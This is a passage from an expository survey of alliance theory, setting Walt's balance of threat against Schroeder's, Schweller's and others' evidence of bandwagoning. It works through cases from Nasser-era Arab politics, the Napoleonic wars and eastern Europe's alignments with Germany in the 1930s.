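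India at first sided with neither superpower. Jawaharlal Nehru, its first prime minister, had written in 1931 that if any power tried to dominate India, all the others would combine to stop it. His policy of non-alignment relied partly on other countries to do the balancing. The policy held until China defeated India in a border war in 1962. India begged for American intervention during the fighting, but China withdrew before intervention was needed. India then took weapons from both superpowers, about $92 million worth from the United States by 1965 and $130 million from the Soviet Union by May 1964.

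In response to such cases, Walt made his distinction between balancing and bandwagoning less strict. *Alliances, balance, and stability* quotes his later view that a state can balance against a potential threat without "unremitting hostility", and would do well to align with one side while staying on good terms with the other. Iran did this in the 1960s, when it remained an American ally while improving its relations with the Soviet Union. This view widens the definition of balancing to include conduct that other scholars would call hedging.

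Iran after its 1979 revolution fits Walt's theory less well. The new government denounced both superpowers, even though it shared a border with the Soviet Union. Walt attributed this to revolutionary ideology and expected Soviet proximity to push Iran back towards at least friendly relations with the United States as its fervour faded. That had not happened by 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up and the pressure ended.

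### Threats from inside the country

Many governments in both regions had more to fear from a coup than from an invasion. *Strategic Alignments Under Fire* applies Walt's framework to Iran from 1925 to 1979 and considers internal as well as external threats. Steven David went further with his theory of omnibalancing, which holds that leaders weigh all the dangers to their rule, foreign and domestic, and may appease a lesser enemy to resist a greater one. He used it to explain Egypt's move to the American side in the 1970s and Ethiopia's move to the Soviet side.

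Schweller replies on Walt's behalf that the leaders David describes are still balancing against whatever most endangers their survival. He adds that a government with little legitimacy is weak by Walt's measures, so Walt would expect it to bandwagon more. The first reply makes it difficult to say what would contradict Walt's theory, because a government that joins a hostile foreign power can still count as balancing if its main threat is a domestic enemy.

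Barnett and Levy (1991), in *Domestic sources of alliances and alignments*, make a more specific objection based on Egypt between 1962 and 1973. They argue that a threatened government's choice between external and internal balancing depends on more than the threat, because heavier taxes and longer military service can turn people against their rulers, whereas an ally may supply weapons or money at less political risk. During these years Egypt fought in Yemen, lost the Sinai to Israel again in 1967 and came to rely heavily on Soviet arms, so its leaders had strong reasons to look abroad for resources.

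Walt had considered the related idea that states choose allies to obtain aid, and found that aid by itself had little effect on whom they chose. Sadat's break with Moscow in 1972, despite large Soviet arms deliveries, supports this finding. But it doesn't answer Barnett and Levy's main point, which is about why a government seeks an ally in the first place. If two governments felt equally threatened, and one signed an alliance while the other raised a larger army, a survey of alliances would record only the first as balancing.

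### Arab solidarity and the failure to balance Iran

Walt found only a modest link between shared ideology and alliance, and he thought some ideologies divided their followers. Pan-Arabism called for a single Arab state, which would have had a single leader, so each government that professed it had reason to fear the others. The union of Egypt and Syria collapsed in 1961 after a coup in Damascus, and a plan to unite Egypt, Syria and Iraq failed two years later.

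Event data, which record thousands of public acts between governments, from threats to visits, and score them as friendly or hostile, suggest that this picture leaves out a good deal of cooperation. A statistical analysis published in 2004 used two such datasets, one for 1948–78 and another for 1966–93, to find out which states behaved alike. Israel's main adversaries stayed on broadly cooperative terms with one another into the 1970s, partly because of their conflict with Israel, which was an important reason. The study attributes this cooperation to Arab nationalism, which made it hard for an Arab leader to break ranks publicly. By the late 1970s the pattern was much less orderly.

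These results are good evidence that Arab politics was not constant rivalry. They don't show why states cooperated, because those that cooperated most were on the front line against Israel and had ordinary security reasons to do so. Nor do they imply that bandwagoning was more common than Walt thought, since solidarity against Israel was still opposition to a threat. Friendly relations also fell well short of joint military action. The 1950 defence treaty had expressed the same solidarity but produced no effective force.

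Ideology can also prevent an alliance that security seems to require. Gause's *Ideologies, Alignments, and Underbalancing in the New Middle East Cold War* examines the years after the Arab uprisings of 2011, when Iran gained more than any other state in the region but other local powers failed to form an effective alliance against it. Gause thinks a version of Walt's theory that gives more weight to ideology and to rulers' fears for their own regimes explains this better than sectarian loyalty or the balance of power does. For example, Saudi Arabia and Turkey both opposed Iran's ally in Syria, but Turkey supported the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement that the Saudi monarchy saw as a threat.

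## Schroeder's evidence from European diplomacy, 1648–1815

Most of the governments Walt studied could turn to a superpower when a neighbour frightened them, but early modern European states had no such outside protector. When France outgrew the other continental powers, first under Louis XIV and again under the Revolution and Napoleon, its neighbours could look for help only to other states that France threatened, or to Britain, which had money and ships but a small army. The period is therefore a better test of whether weaker states combine against a state that seeks to dominate them.

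In *Historical Reality vs. Neo-realist Theory* (1994), Schroeder argued that most states preferred to protect their vital interests by hiding, transcending or bandwagoning rather than balancing, even when the threat was plain. Neorealism, the branch of realism that Waltz founded, explains what states do mainly by anarchy and the distribution of power. Schroeder's article covers about three hundred years, and the exchange of letters in Elman and colleagues reviews its main cases.

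Schroeder argues from cases, without listing every alignment decision of the period and classifying each by a fixed rule. His "most" is therefore the judgement of a historian who knew the diplomatic record extremely well, and some political scientists have read that record differently.

### The Bavarian exchange of 1785

The Holy Roman Empire was a loose union of several hundred German territories under an elected emperor, with its own laws and courts. In 1784 and 1785 the emperor Joseph II, who also ruled Austria, tried to trade most of the Austrian Netherlands, roughly modern Belgium, for Bavaria. Bavaria bordered his Austrian lands, so the exchange would have made him much stronger inside Germany. When he tried to take part of Bavaria in 1778, Prussia went to war to stop him.

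The German princes responded in several ways. Charles Theodore, the ruler of Bavaria, was willing to make the exchange. His heir, the duke of Zweibrücken, refused and appealed to Prussia. In July 1785 Frederick the Great of Prussia formed a League of Princes with Saxony and Hanover. Some smaller rulers joined it, including the archbishop of Mainz and the margrave of Baden, but the archbishops of Cologne and Trier stayed out. Some of the smallest states had earlier wanted a union of their own that would uphold imperial law against both Prussia and Austria. Schroeder uses this proposed union as his example of transcending. Joseph gave up his plan.

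A study that recorded only the outcome would count 1785 as successful balancing. Schroeder used the crisis to show that states responded to the same threat with different strategies, of which balancing was only one. The Elmans reply that each state chose the strategy that suited its strength, since Prussia could resist Austria by force and the smallest states could not. This explains why Prussia acted differently from its small neighbours, but it explains less well why Mainz joined the League and Trier did not, since both were church territories that Austria or Prussia could have defeated without much difficulty.

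The case is also hard to classify. Prussia had seized Silesia from Austria in 1740, so it was not an obviously safe ally. A small state that joined Frederick's league opposed Austria but also accepted Prussian leadership, which another historian might call seeking shelter.

### The wars with France, power by power

France declared war on Austria in April 1792, and the fighting continued until Napoleon abdicated in April 1814, apart from one general peace in 1802–03. The table shows six states' formal relations with France during those years. The last column includes times when a defeated state was at peace but had little freedom to act.

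| State | At war with France | Allied with France | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prussia | 1792–95, 1806–07, 1813–14 | 1806, 1812–13 | 1795–1806, 1807–12 |
| Austria | 1792–97, 1799–1801, 1805, 1809, 1813–14 | 1812–13 | 1797–99, 1801–05, 1806–09, 1809–12, part of 1813 |
| Russia | 1798–1800, 1805–07, 1812–14 | 1807–12 | 1792–98, 1800–05 |
| Spain | 1793–95, 1808–14 | 1796–1808 | 1792–93, 1795–96 |
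| Britain | 1793–1802, 1803–14 | Never | 1792–93, 1802–03 |
| Bavaria | 1793–96, 1799–1801, 1813–14 | 1805–13 | 1792–93, 1796–99, 1801–05 |

Prussia comes closest of the great powers to Schroeder's description. It invaded France alongside Austria in 1792 but soon turned its attention to Poland, which it was dividing with its neighbours. In April 1794 Britain and the Dutch Republic agreed to pay for more than 60,000 Prussian soldiers. A year later Prussia made a separate peace at Basel anyway, partly to free its army for the last partition of Poland. It then stayed neutral for more than ten years.

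In November 1805 Prussia promised Russia that it would fight Napoleon if he rejected Prussian mediation. Napoleon defeated the Austrians and Russians at Austerlitz in December, before Prussia had acted, and the Prussian envoy signed an alliance with him instead. Prussia's reward was Hanover, which belonged to the British king, so Britain declared war on Prussia. Within months Napoleon was offering to return Hanover to Britain. When Prussia went to war with him in October 1806, Austria had already been beaten and the Russian army was still far away. Prussia lost most of its army at Jena and Auerstedt, and about half its territory in the peace of Tilsit in July 1807. In 1812 it supplied 20,000 men for Napoleon's invasion of Russia.

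Austria is the hardest case for Schroeder's argument. It fought France five times and started the wars of 1805 and 1809, the second with no other great power fighting alongside it on the continent. Yet it also took what it could from its settlements with France. At Campo Formio in 1797, it gave up the Austrian Netherlands and Lombardy and received Venice. After the defeat of 1809, its foreign minister, Klemens von Metternich, sought accommodation with France. Napoleon married the emperor's daughter in 1810, and in 1812 Austria sent about 30,000 men against Russia, while privately assuring the Russians that its troops would do little damage.

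Russia was the power furthest from France and could wait. Catherine the Great denounced the Revolution but sent no army against it, and meanwhile took more of Poland. Her son Paul joined the war at the end of 1798, quarrelled with both Austria and Britain, and withdrew. By December 1800 he was organising a league of northern states against British interference with neutral shipping. His successor, Alexander, fought Napoleon from 1805 until the Russian defeat at Friedland in June 1807. He then became Napoleon's ally, joined the trade blockade of Britain and conquered Finland from Sweden with French approval. The alliance weakened after Alexander reopened his ports to neutral ships in 1810, and Napoleon invaded in June 1812.

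Spain was France's ally for longer than any other state in the table. It fought France from 1793 until 1795, when it made peace after French troops had entered Catalonia and the Basque provinces. In August 1796 it signed an alliance with France against Britain. It lost much of its fleet at Trafalgar in 1805, and in 1807 it agreed to divide Portugal with Napoleon. The French troops who entered Spain to invade Portugal stayed, Napoleon gave the Spanish throne to his brother, and the country revolted in May 1808.

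Britain fought for about twenty of the twenty-two years and never allied with France. The Channel and the navy made a French invasion unlikely, so a lost campaign on the continent did not force Britain to accept French terms.

The smaller German states mostly did as Schroeder describes. Bavaria signed an alliance with Napoleon in August 1805, and Baden and Württemberg soon followed. In July 1806 sixteen German states formed the Confederation of the Rhine under Napoleon's protection, and most of the others joined later. Their rulers supplied soldiers in return for grander titles and the lands of even smaller neighbours. The ruler of Hesse-Kassel tried to stay neutral when Prussia and France went to war in 1806. Napoleon expelled him and later gave most of his territory to a new kingdom for one of Napoleon's brothers.

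### How much of this was balancing

Every continental state in the table both fought France and allied with it at some point. Whether hiding and bandwagoning were the main response depends on what one counts.

The great powers and Spain appear to have balanced often if we count decisions to fight. Prussia, Austria, Russia, Spain and Britain went to war with France fifteen times between them before 1815. France declared war or struck first in six of these cases. In the other nine, a state chose to open hostilities or to join others already fighting. Declarations of war are an imperfect guide to who wanted a war, but nine is a large number for a period in which balancing was supposedly rare.

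Counting the time states spent at war gives Schroeder more support. Prussia was at war with France for only about five of the twenty-two years, and Russia for five or six. Before 1813, at least three of the four great powers opposed to France were fighting it together for only about four years in all, and all four did not fight it at once until August 1813. Most states opposed France at some point, but they did so in turn, which let France defeat them separately.

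Time at war is also a biased measure of balancing. Austria's war of 1805 lasted less than four months because Napoleon won it quickly. The long peace that followed counts as years of not balancing, though it reflects Austria's defeat as much as its preference. Whiteneck (2001), in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, makes this point central to his case against Schroeder. He argues that continental states usually came to terms with France after it had beaten them in battle, and that a defeated state's submission should not count as a decision to bandwagon. In his reading, five of the seven states that faced French aggression fought first.

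Whiteneck is right about Austria, which settled with France only after defeats, and about Prussia and Russia in 1807. His explanation works less well for other departures. He dates Prussia's first exit to 1793 and attributes it to losses in the Rhineland, but Prussia left in 1795, when France did not threaten its core territory and it had a pressing interest in Poland. Russia left in 1800 because of Paul's quarrels with his allies, as Whiteneck accepts. Whiteneck also holds that Austria's defeat in 1805 let Napoleon bring Bavaria under his influence, but Bavaria had signed its alliance with France in August, before the fighting began.

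Whiteneck argues that Spain had no real choice because it had to "join or die". But under Walt's definition, joining a conqueror out of fear is a standard example of bandwagoning. Only a definition closer to Schweller's, which stresses gain, would exclude Spain because it acted under duress. Some states that gave way to France also profited from it, as Russia did in Finland.

Bavaria's alliance with Napoleon can count as balancing, but that depends on a judgement about what its ruler feared. Austria had tried to acquire Bavaria twice within living memory, and its army invaded in September 1805. If the Bavarian government feared Austria more than France, Walt would classify the alliance as balancing against the greater threat, while Waltz would look at which coalition was stronger. Schroeder's general point still holds, because Bavaria did not help to restrain the state that was coming to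 dominate Europe.

### Why no effective coalition formed before 1813

In *Balancing, Stability, and War*, the political scientists Rosecrance and Lo (1996) accept Schroeder's reading and try to explain it. They argue that Napoleonic France threatened the international system at least as much as the Soviet Union did between 1945 and 1989, yet states balanced against the Soviet Union and did not balance against Napoleon until 1813. They reject the usual explanation that buck-passing was easier in Napoleon's Europe because it had several great powers, while the Cold War had two. In their view, neither system had just two great powers, and one state was the obvious threat in both.

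Their claim that nobody balanced before 1813 is too strong if balancing includes fighting, given the wars against France in 1805, 1806 and 1809. A narrower claim, that no coalition was large and lasting enough to stop France, is easier to defend. According to Whiteneck, they also argue that France's opponents had far greater resources than France. If so, Waltz's definition is awkward to apply. Waltz would say that a state that joined France was balancing, because it joined the side with fewer resources, even though France had the strongest army on the continent.

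Rosecrance and Lo explain the failure with a series of games between France and each state that might oppose it. France could offer a state rewards for staying out of a coalition or threaten to punish it for joining. Each French victory made the threats more believable, so staying out became tolerable for states that expected little British help on land.

Whiteneck adapts this game to show what he thinks British support changed. In the table below, the first number in each pair is the continental state's ranking of the outcome and the second is France's, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

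| Continental state's choice | France offers rewards | France threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out, without British leadership | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Join, without British leadership | 4, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Stay out, with British leadership | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Join, with British leadership | 2, 1 | 4, 2 |

France does better by threatening than by offering rewards, whatever the other state does, so the result lies in the right-hand column. A threatened state prefers to join if Britain actively leads (4 against 1) and to stay out if it doesn't (2 against 1). Whiteneck points out that British subsidies to allies rose from £9.5 million in 1793–1802 to £23.25 million in 1803–12, and that from 1808 a British army was fighting in Spain and Portugal.

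Whiteneck assumed the numbers in the table, so the game illustrates his argument but does not test it. Austria's entry into the war of 1805 with British money fits the argument well, but Prussia's behavior fits it badly. Prussia took a British subsidy in 1794 and left the war within a year, and in October 1806 it attacked Napoleon while still formally at war with Britain.

Whiteneck also argues, more broadly, that the anti-French coalitions were a long-term form of bandwagoning with Britain. He calculates that by 1786 a British-led group of trading partners accounted for 73 per cent of European trade, and he thinks its members preferred Britain's commercial order to Napoleon's. Commercial ties may well have made Britain a more attractive ally, but they already existed in 1795, when Prussia and Spain made peace with France.

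The biggest change before 1813 was France's loss of an army in Russia. Napoleon invaded in 1812 with around 600,000 men, including his allies' contingents, and few of them returned. That December, the Prussian general Ludwig Yorck signed a truce with the Russians without his king's permission. Prussia allied with Russia in February 1813 and went to war with France in March. This was still a considerable risk, since Napoleon raised a new army and won two battles that May.

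Austria waited until August to join the coalition, after Metternich had offered to mediate during a summer truce and Napoleon had refused his terms. Bavaria changed sides on 8 October, about a week before the decisive battle of Leipzig, after the allies had promised to respect its independence. Saxony's king stayed with Napoleon and afterwards lost more than a third of his territory to Prussia. The coalition of 1813 is the main example of European states combining to bring down a hegemon, but some of its members joined only when it was likely to win. Prussia's decision in March was balancing on almost any definition, while Bavaria's in October looks much more like bandwagoning with the new winner.

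### The age of Louis XIV

Schroeder found much the same reluctance in the time of Louis XIV, who governed France from 1661 to 1715. Most states did not try to balance against France, in his account, because they knew that they could not fight a great power on equal terms. The Elmans list several of the cases in which he thought that rulers preferred territory or trade:

- The Dutch negotiated with France over a division of the Spanish Netherlands, the territory that separated them from it, when they might have opposed French expansion there.
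- Austria often cared more about conquering Ottoman land to its south-east than about restraining France in the west.
- William III, who ruled both England and the Dutch Republic, agreed with Louis to divide the Spanish inheritance. The agreement would have served English commerce while adding to French power.

Large coalitions nevertheless fought Louis from 1689 to 1697 and again from 1701 to 1714. Schroeder did not count England's entry into the second war as balancing, because he held that it fought for colonial and commercial gain. If motives decide what counts as balancing, he has a strong case, since few governments fight only to preserve a balance of power. But the English army still fought France, and Louis had to deal with it whatever the government in London wanted.

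Schroeder's treatment of eastern Europe relies less on motives. After Peter the Great of Russia defeated the Swedish army at Poltava in 1709, smaller powers joined the Russian side, mainly to get a share of Sweden's empire. They helped a rising power destroy a declining one, and Russia came out of the war as the strongest state in the region. Under Waltz's theory, we would expect at least some of them to have worried about Russia's growing power sooner.

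### The Elmans' reply and Schroeder's answer

Colin and Miriam Elman accept Schroeder's main finding. They write that he gives important evidence that states do not balance in the aggregate. They also think he tested Waltz more fairly than most critics, because he looked at a long period while others picked a single convenient war. Their acceptance has helped make Schroeder's result widely known, but it does not independently confirm the result, because they took his account of the history largely as given and argued about what it meant. Whiteneck re-examined part of the history and disagreed with Schroeder's account.

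They deny that the finding refutes realism. They argue that hiding is a form of self-help, and that Schroeder's own cases show states reacting to foreign dangers with the means they had. Between 1793 and 1813, for example, governments changed their policies as they came to understand how powerful revolutionary France was. Joining a conqueror for territory also fits the realist assumption that states pursue power and weigh gains against risks.

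The Elmans also object to Schroeder's use of motives. They explain that Waltz treats motives as assumptions of a simplified model, and that a model should be judged by its predictions. An economist does not give up the theory of markets after finding a firm that fails to maximise its profits. This is a reasonable defence of how Waltz theorises, and it directly affects the English case, since on this view it matters that England fought France, not why. The defence is less helpful in dealing with Prussia's ten years of neutrality.

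The Elmans suggest keeping Waltz's theory until somebody produces a better one. In the meantime, scholars could adjust its assumptions, or work out the conditions under which it holds and use other theories where it doesn't. Schroeder showed that several responses were common but did not offer a theory that predicts which one a given state will choose.

In a short reply published alongside the Elmans' letter, Schroeder argued that they had made neorealism too broad to be proved wrong. If balancing, hiding and bandwagoning all count as self-help, then whatever a state does confirms the theory. He added that assumptions such as "states look after themselves" are part of what we mean by a state, so they cannot explain why one state fought Napoleon and another joined him. He compared the result to "the night in which all cows are black". He did not contest the charge that he had defined neorealism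 too narrowly, and said that he would not discuss the theory further, at least in that journal.

Schroeder is right that a theory that permits every response cannot be used to predict how common each will be, but he overstates the point. The Elmans had named findings that would count against them, such as governments regularly letting domestic pressures override foreign dangers. Schroeder replied that all such alternatives were empty, yet according to the Elmans, his own article attributed England's entry into the war of 1689 to domestic influences. Paul's abrupt change of side in 1800 might be another example. However the dispute about realism as a whole is settled, Schroeder's cases count against Waltz's narrower prediction, because they suggest that most states balanced late, briefly or not at all.

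Schroeder returned to the subject in a 2010 chapter called *Not even for the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries*. The title is a reply to a remark attributed to the political scientist Stanley Hoffmann, that Waltz's theory was a good one for the seventeenth century. Schroeder grants that, on the surface, neorealism seems to suit a period of almost constant crises and wars, and to explain why weaker powers hid from would-be hegemons, joined them or combined against them. If neorealism can account for all three responses, showing that one of them was the most frequent would do little to refute it as a whole. A reviewer in Times Higher Education found that the chapter showed neorealism to be a poor guide even to the years 1648–1789, when states fought repeatedly but also kept trying to establish ground rules for a more orderly society of states. The small German princes who appealed to imperial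 law in 1785 were part of that effort, but a list of alliances would include them only once they had joined Prussia's alliance.

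## Joining the stronger side: motives and the 1930s

Many of the German princes who allied with Napoleon gained land and titles by doing so, so fear alone doesn't explain their choice. More generally, Schweller thinks Waltz and Walt were both wrong to treat balancing and bandwagoning as two ways of seeking security. He argues that states balance to keep what they have, but usually bandwagon to get something they want. Balancing demands so much of a state that only a serious threat makes it worthwhile, while bandwagoning often demands little and requires no threat.

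If Schweller is right, Walt's survey of threatened states was bound to miss most bandwagoning. Schweller makes the same complaint about Labs, who looked only at small states trying to keep what they had and excluded, without explanation, those that joined the stronger side for spoils.

### Buying allies and frightening them

Louis XIV's preparations for his attack on the Dutch Republic in 1672 are a good example of Schweller's argument. England and Sweden had recently been allied with the Dutch against France. In the Treaty of Dover (1670), Charles II of England agreed to join Louis in attacking the Dutch in return for £225,000 a year and territory around the Scheldt estuary. Sweden changed sides in April 1672, several German princes took French subsidies, and the Austrian emperor promised to stay neutral. France was not about to invade England or Sweden, so neither needed the alliance for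 protection.

Schweller argues that rewards hold a coalition together better than force does, because a coerced ally deserts at the first opportunity. But Louis XIV's paid allies were not very loyal either. The emperor joined the Dutch side in 1673, and England made peace the following year.

A state may also join the stronger side for safety when neither side threatens it more than the other, because it expects the losers to suffer. Schweller thinks Italian states reasoned this way in the War of the Spanish Succession, when they went over to Austria after its army defeated the French at Chiari in 1701.

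He distinguishes several types of bandwagoning:

| Type | Why the state joins | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Jackal | To share the spoils of an expanding power | Hungary supported Germany in 1938–39 and received Czechoslovak land |
| Piling on | To profit from a victory that is already certain, or to avoid the winners' anger | Turkey declared war on Germany in February 1945, just in time to qualify for the conference that founded the United Nations |
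| Wave of the future | Because one side seems bound to prevail | Japan moved back towards Germany after the German victories of May 1940 |
| Contagion, or domino effect | Because a neighbour's decision starts a chain reaction | Arab governments sought settlements with Israel after its 1993 agreement with the Palestine Liberation Organization |

The first two types fit the ordinary meaning of bandwagoning, but the others fit it less well. Japan also wanted the French and Dutch colonies in south-east Asia, which the German victories had left exposed, so it could equally be classed as a jackal. Arab governments that negotiated with Israel were following an example more than joining a stronger coalition. Schweller also includes the spread of liberal democracy after 1989. A definition this wide is bound to make bandwagoning look common. He gives many cases from five centuries, but he doesn't compare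 their number with the number of balancing cases.

### Schweller's balance of interests

Schweller proposes to explain alignments by a balance of interests instead of a balance of threats. Let *x* be the cost a state would pay to gain what it wants, and *y* the cost it would pay to keep what it has. Its interest is *x* − *y*, and he names four kinds of state along this scale:

- Lions, with a strongly negative score, are satisfied great powers. They balance, or pass the buck if they think others will do the work.
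- Lambs have a slightly negative score and will pay little either to defend themselves or to expand. They appease, keep their distance or bandwagon.
- Jackals have a positive score. They want more than they have, but they also value what they have, so they prefer to follow a stronger state and take few risks.
- Wolves, such as Hitler's Germany, have the highest scores. They will risk their own survival to expand, and other states join them.

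A single score can't separate these types. A state that would sacrifice 2 units to defend itself and 1 to expand scores −1, as does a state that would sacrifice 9 and 8. The first would probably give way to an invader, while the second would fight. Schweller describes lambs as states that would sacrifice little for either goal, so a historian would have to estimate the two amounts separately, preferably from evidence that predates the alignment.

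Some of his classifications look doubtful. He lists Czechoslovakia and France among the lambs of the 1930s, but Czechoslovakia mobilised its army in September 1938 and gave way only after its allies abandoned it, and France went to war a year later.

*Jumping on the Bandwagon* (Sweeney and Fritz, 2004) also offers an explanation based on interests, but for alliances among great powers. Weak states may have similar ambitions, but are much less likely to achieve them without a stronger partner.

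### Governments that join to stay in office

Deborah Larson asked why states in similar positions make opposite choices. According to Schweller, she answered that a state's strength depends on its institutions and on whether its people accept their rulers' authority, as well as on its size and army. A fragile government can have good reasons to side with a strong foreign power. Doing so may end the power's support for subversion against the government, weaken the government's domestic rivals, and bring economic aid and a share in the prestige of the power's victories.

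Larson argues from the interests of rulers, which may differ from those of the country. A government that would otherwise fall might still want an alliance that takes away much of the state's independence. But the argument assumes the alliance makes the government more secure at home, which depends on what the public thinks of the new ally. Romania in 1940 supports this assumption, but Yugoslavia in 1941 contradicts it.

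### Hungary, Bulgaria and Italy

In March 1936, Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, which the peace settlement had demilitarised, and two years later he annexed Austria. At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France let him take the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. He occupied the rest of the Czech lands in March 1939 and attacked Poland that September. From September 1940, states could formally ally with Germany by signing the Tripartite Pact, Germany's alliance with Italy and Japan.

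The table summarises how six states responded.

| State | Main aim or fear | Alignment with Germany | What it gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Recovering land it lost after the First World War | Close from autumn 1938, Tripartite Pact in November 1940 | Parts of Czechoslovakia, Romania and Yugoslavia |
| Bulgaria | Recovering land it lost in 1913 and 1919 | Tripartite Pact in March 1941 | Southern Dobruja from Romania, and control of Yugoslav and Greek land |
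| Italy | Dominating the Mediterranean | Partnership from 1936, alliance in May 1939, war in June 1940 | Some French and Yugoslav land, until 1943 |
| Romania | Keeping land it gained between 1913 and 1919 | Tripartite Pact in November 1940 | Land it had just lost to the Soviet Union, until 1944 |
| Yugoslavia | Avoiding attack by Italy, and later by Germany | Tripartite Pact on 25 March 1941 | Nothing |
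| Poland | Keeping its independence and borders | None, though it also took Czechoslovak land in 1938 | The Těšín district, for eleven months |

Hungary was a cautious jackal. It wanted back the territory it had lost to its neighbours in the 1920 Treaty of Trianon, but it was too weak to take any of it alone. In 1938, its army had enough ammunition for two days of fighting, according to Savic and Shirkey. That August, Hitler offered it Slovakia in return for help in attacking Czechoslovakia, warning that anyone who hoped "to sit at the table must at least help in the kitchen".

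Hungary refused. Its prime minister, Béla Imrédy, expected France to defend Czechoslovakia, and the head of state, Miklós Horthy, told Hitler that Britain would win in the end. After France abandoned Czechoslovakia at Munich, Hungary moved quickly towards Germany. In November 1938 Germany and Italy awarded it a strip of southern Czechoslovakia, and the following March Hungary occupied the country's eastern tip. But it refused to let Germany use its railways against Poland in September 1939, and it allowed at least 70,000 Poles to escape across its territory.

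Hungary wanted the same land before and after Munich, so ambition explains why it eventually joined Germany but not when. The timing depended on whether it expected Britain and France to fight.

Bulgaria also wanted lost territory back, and it regained southern Dobruja in September 1940 after Germany pressured Romania. Schweller treats Bulgaria as a state that Hitler lured with land, while Savic and Shirkey stress that it gave in to pressure. Both seem right. Bulgaria did not join the pact until 1 March 1941, when German troops in Romania were about to cross its territory to attack Greece. It then occupied much of Macedonia and Thrace, but it never declared war on the Soviet Union, from which it wanted no land.

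Italy, the weakest of the great powers, at first opposed Germany. In 1934 Mussolini moved troops to the Austrian border to discourage a Nazi takeover. He changed course after Britain and France supported sanctions on Italy for invading Ethiopia. In 1936 Hitler told the Italian foreign minister that any change in the Mediterranean balance of power should favour Italy. Britain and France could hardly offer this, because Italy's gains would be at their expense.

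Waltz argues that lesser states are safer and more appreciated on the weaker side. Schweller replies that Mussolini expected more appreciation and more freedom of action as Hitler's partner. The alliance with Germany was disastrous, but Schweller points out that Italy lost because its side became the weaker one once the United States entered the war. In 1943 Italy surrendered and declared war on Germany.

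### Romania and Yugoslavia

Romania wanted only to keep what it had. It was allied with Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia against Hungary in the Little Entente and had close relations with France. Savic and Shirkey describe how it gradually gave up this policy. France's failure to respond when Germany remilitarised the Rhineland made French promises less credible. The Munich agreement then removed Czechoslovakia as a military power, which left the Little Entente useless. Czechoslovakia had also supplied about 70 per cent of Romania's imported arms.

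King Carol visited London and Paris in November 1938 but got no commitment of aid, so he made an unscheduled stop in Berlin on the way home. In spring 1939 Romania signed an economic treaty with Germany and, three weeks later, accepted a British and French guarantee of its territory.

None of this protected Romania. In the summer of 1940 the Soviet Union took Bessarabia and northern Bukovina, and Germany and Italy awarded northern Transylvania to Hungary. Carol lost power in September, the month Romania also ceded southern Dobruja. The new ruler, General Ion Antonescu, signed the Tripartite Pact in November, even though Germany had helped arrange some of these losses. Only a German victory over the Soviet Union could recover Bessarabia. Antonescu's authority at home depended on recovering land, which is close to the motive Larson describes. Romania later sent more troops to the eastern front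 than any other ally of Germany.

Schweller counts Romania as a lamb seeking protection from the Soviet Union, Hungary and Bulgaria. Savic and Shirkey think Romania joined Germany mainly to win back territory. The two motives are hard to separate, because a state trying to regain what it lost a few months earlier is both defending its possessions and seeking to expand. Walt could reasonably call the decision balancing if Antonescu feared the Soviet Union more than Germany.

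Yugoslavia held out longer. Its regent, Prince Paul, favoured Britain and France, but by early 1941 Germany and its allies almost surrounded the country. On 6 March the army told ministers that a German invasion would quickly take the north and the main cities. Troops could retreat to the Bosnian mountains, where they had supplies for six weeks. Britain offered money and equipment but had no troops to spare.

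Paul's government asked Germany to respect its borders, keep German troops out, excuse it from fighting Greece and give it access to the Aegean Sea at Salonika. It hoped bargaining would gain time, but Germany accepted every condition, and Yugoslavia joined the pact on 25 March. Two days later officers, most of them Serbs, overthrew the government. Germany invaded on 6 April, and the Yugoslav army surrendered eleven days later.

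Yugoslavia is the clearest of the six cases of joining out of fear, and the one that most weakens Larson's argument. Its agreement with the strongest power in Europe was deeply unpopular among Serbs, and the already fragile government lost office because of it.

Trade with Germany gave Romania, Yugoslavia and Hungary more to lose by resisting it. Germany paid above the market price for their farm products, but under its clearing accounts they had to spend most of the proceeds on German goods. They could not easily sell the same crops elsewhere, and their armies came to depend on German weapons and spare parts.

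### Poland

Poland appears to have joined the stronger side for gain in October 1938 and to have balanced against it less than a year later. During the Munich crisis it demanded the Těšín district from Czechoslovakia, which Savic and Shirkey call limited bandwagoning. But Poland delivered its ultimatum only after Britain and France had accepted Germany's demands. A member of Foreign Minister Józef Beck's staff had told the British that Poland would fight alongside them if they resisted Germany, and would otherwise take Těšín.

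In 1939 Germany made demands on Poland itself, over Gdańsk (Danzig) and the Polish Corridor, which separated East Prussia from the rest of Germany. Poland refused, although Beck had little confidence in French or British help, and although Poland was no safer than Romania and much more exposed than Hungary. Hitler was asking for Polish territory and could offer little to make up for its loss, so bandwagoning was no longer attractive.

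### Kaufman's challenge and Walt's reply

In 1992 Robert Kaufman used the 1930s to challenge Walt's view that states usually balance. As Schweller summarises the argument, Hitler "gave ample warning" that he would lead a powerful and dissatisfied Germany into conflict with other states. If states balance against threats, Britain and France should have balanced against Germany, but they appeased it and rearmed slowly. Kaufman blamed democratic politics, which he thought delays balancing and makes it less effective.

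Walt replied that Hitler's intentions were ambiguous before Munich and that the democracies responded vigorously after March 1939. Schweller finds the reply convincing, and it is largely right about Britain and France, which went to war over Poland that September.

The reply works less well for eastern Europe. According to Savic and Shirkey, Hungarian leaders learned in November 1937 that Hitler wanted all of Bohemia and Moravia, well beyond the Sudetenland. In June 1938 Beck told the American ambassador that he feared Germany would try to annex Gdańsk, the Corridor and Upper Silesia. Savic and Shirkey find that Poland, Yugoslavia, Romania and Hungary all judged Hitler's aims fairly accurately. They changed their policies because of growing evidence that Britain and France would not, or could not, form an effective coalition against him. Resistance did not generally harden after March 1939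 either. Poland stood firm, but Hungary moved closer to Germany and Romania tried to stay on good terms with both sides.

*Alliances, balance, and stability* accepts that the diplomatic history of the 1930s does not support Walt's thesis, but calls the period "hardly a typical decade". This concession is not entirely independent support for Kaufman, because the paper cites his manuscript. Walt regarded several eastern European alignments with Germany as bandwagoning. They also fit his exceptions, since these states were weak and had no ally able to reach them. The decade therefore counts against balancing as a general rule for weak states, but not against Walt's account of when they bandwagon.

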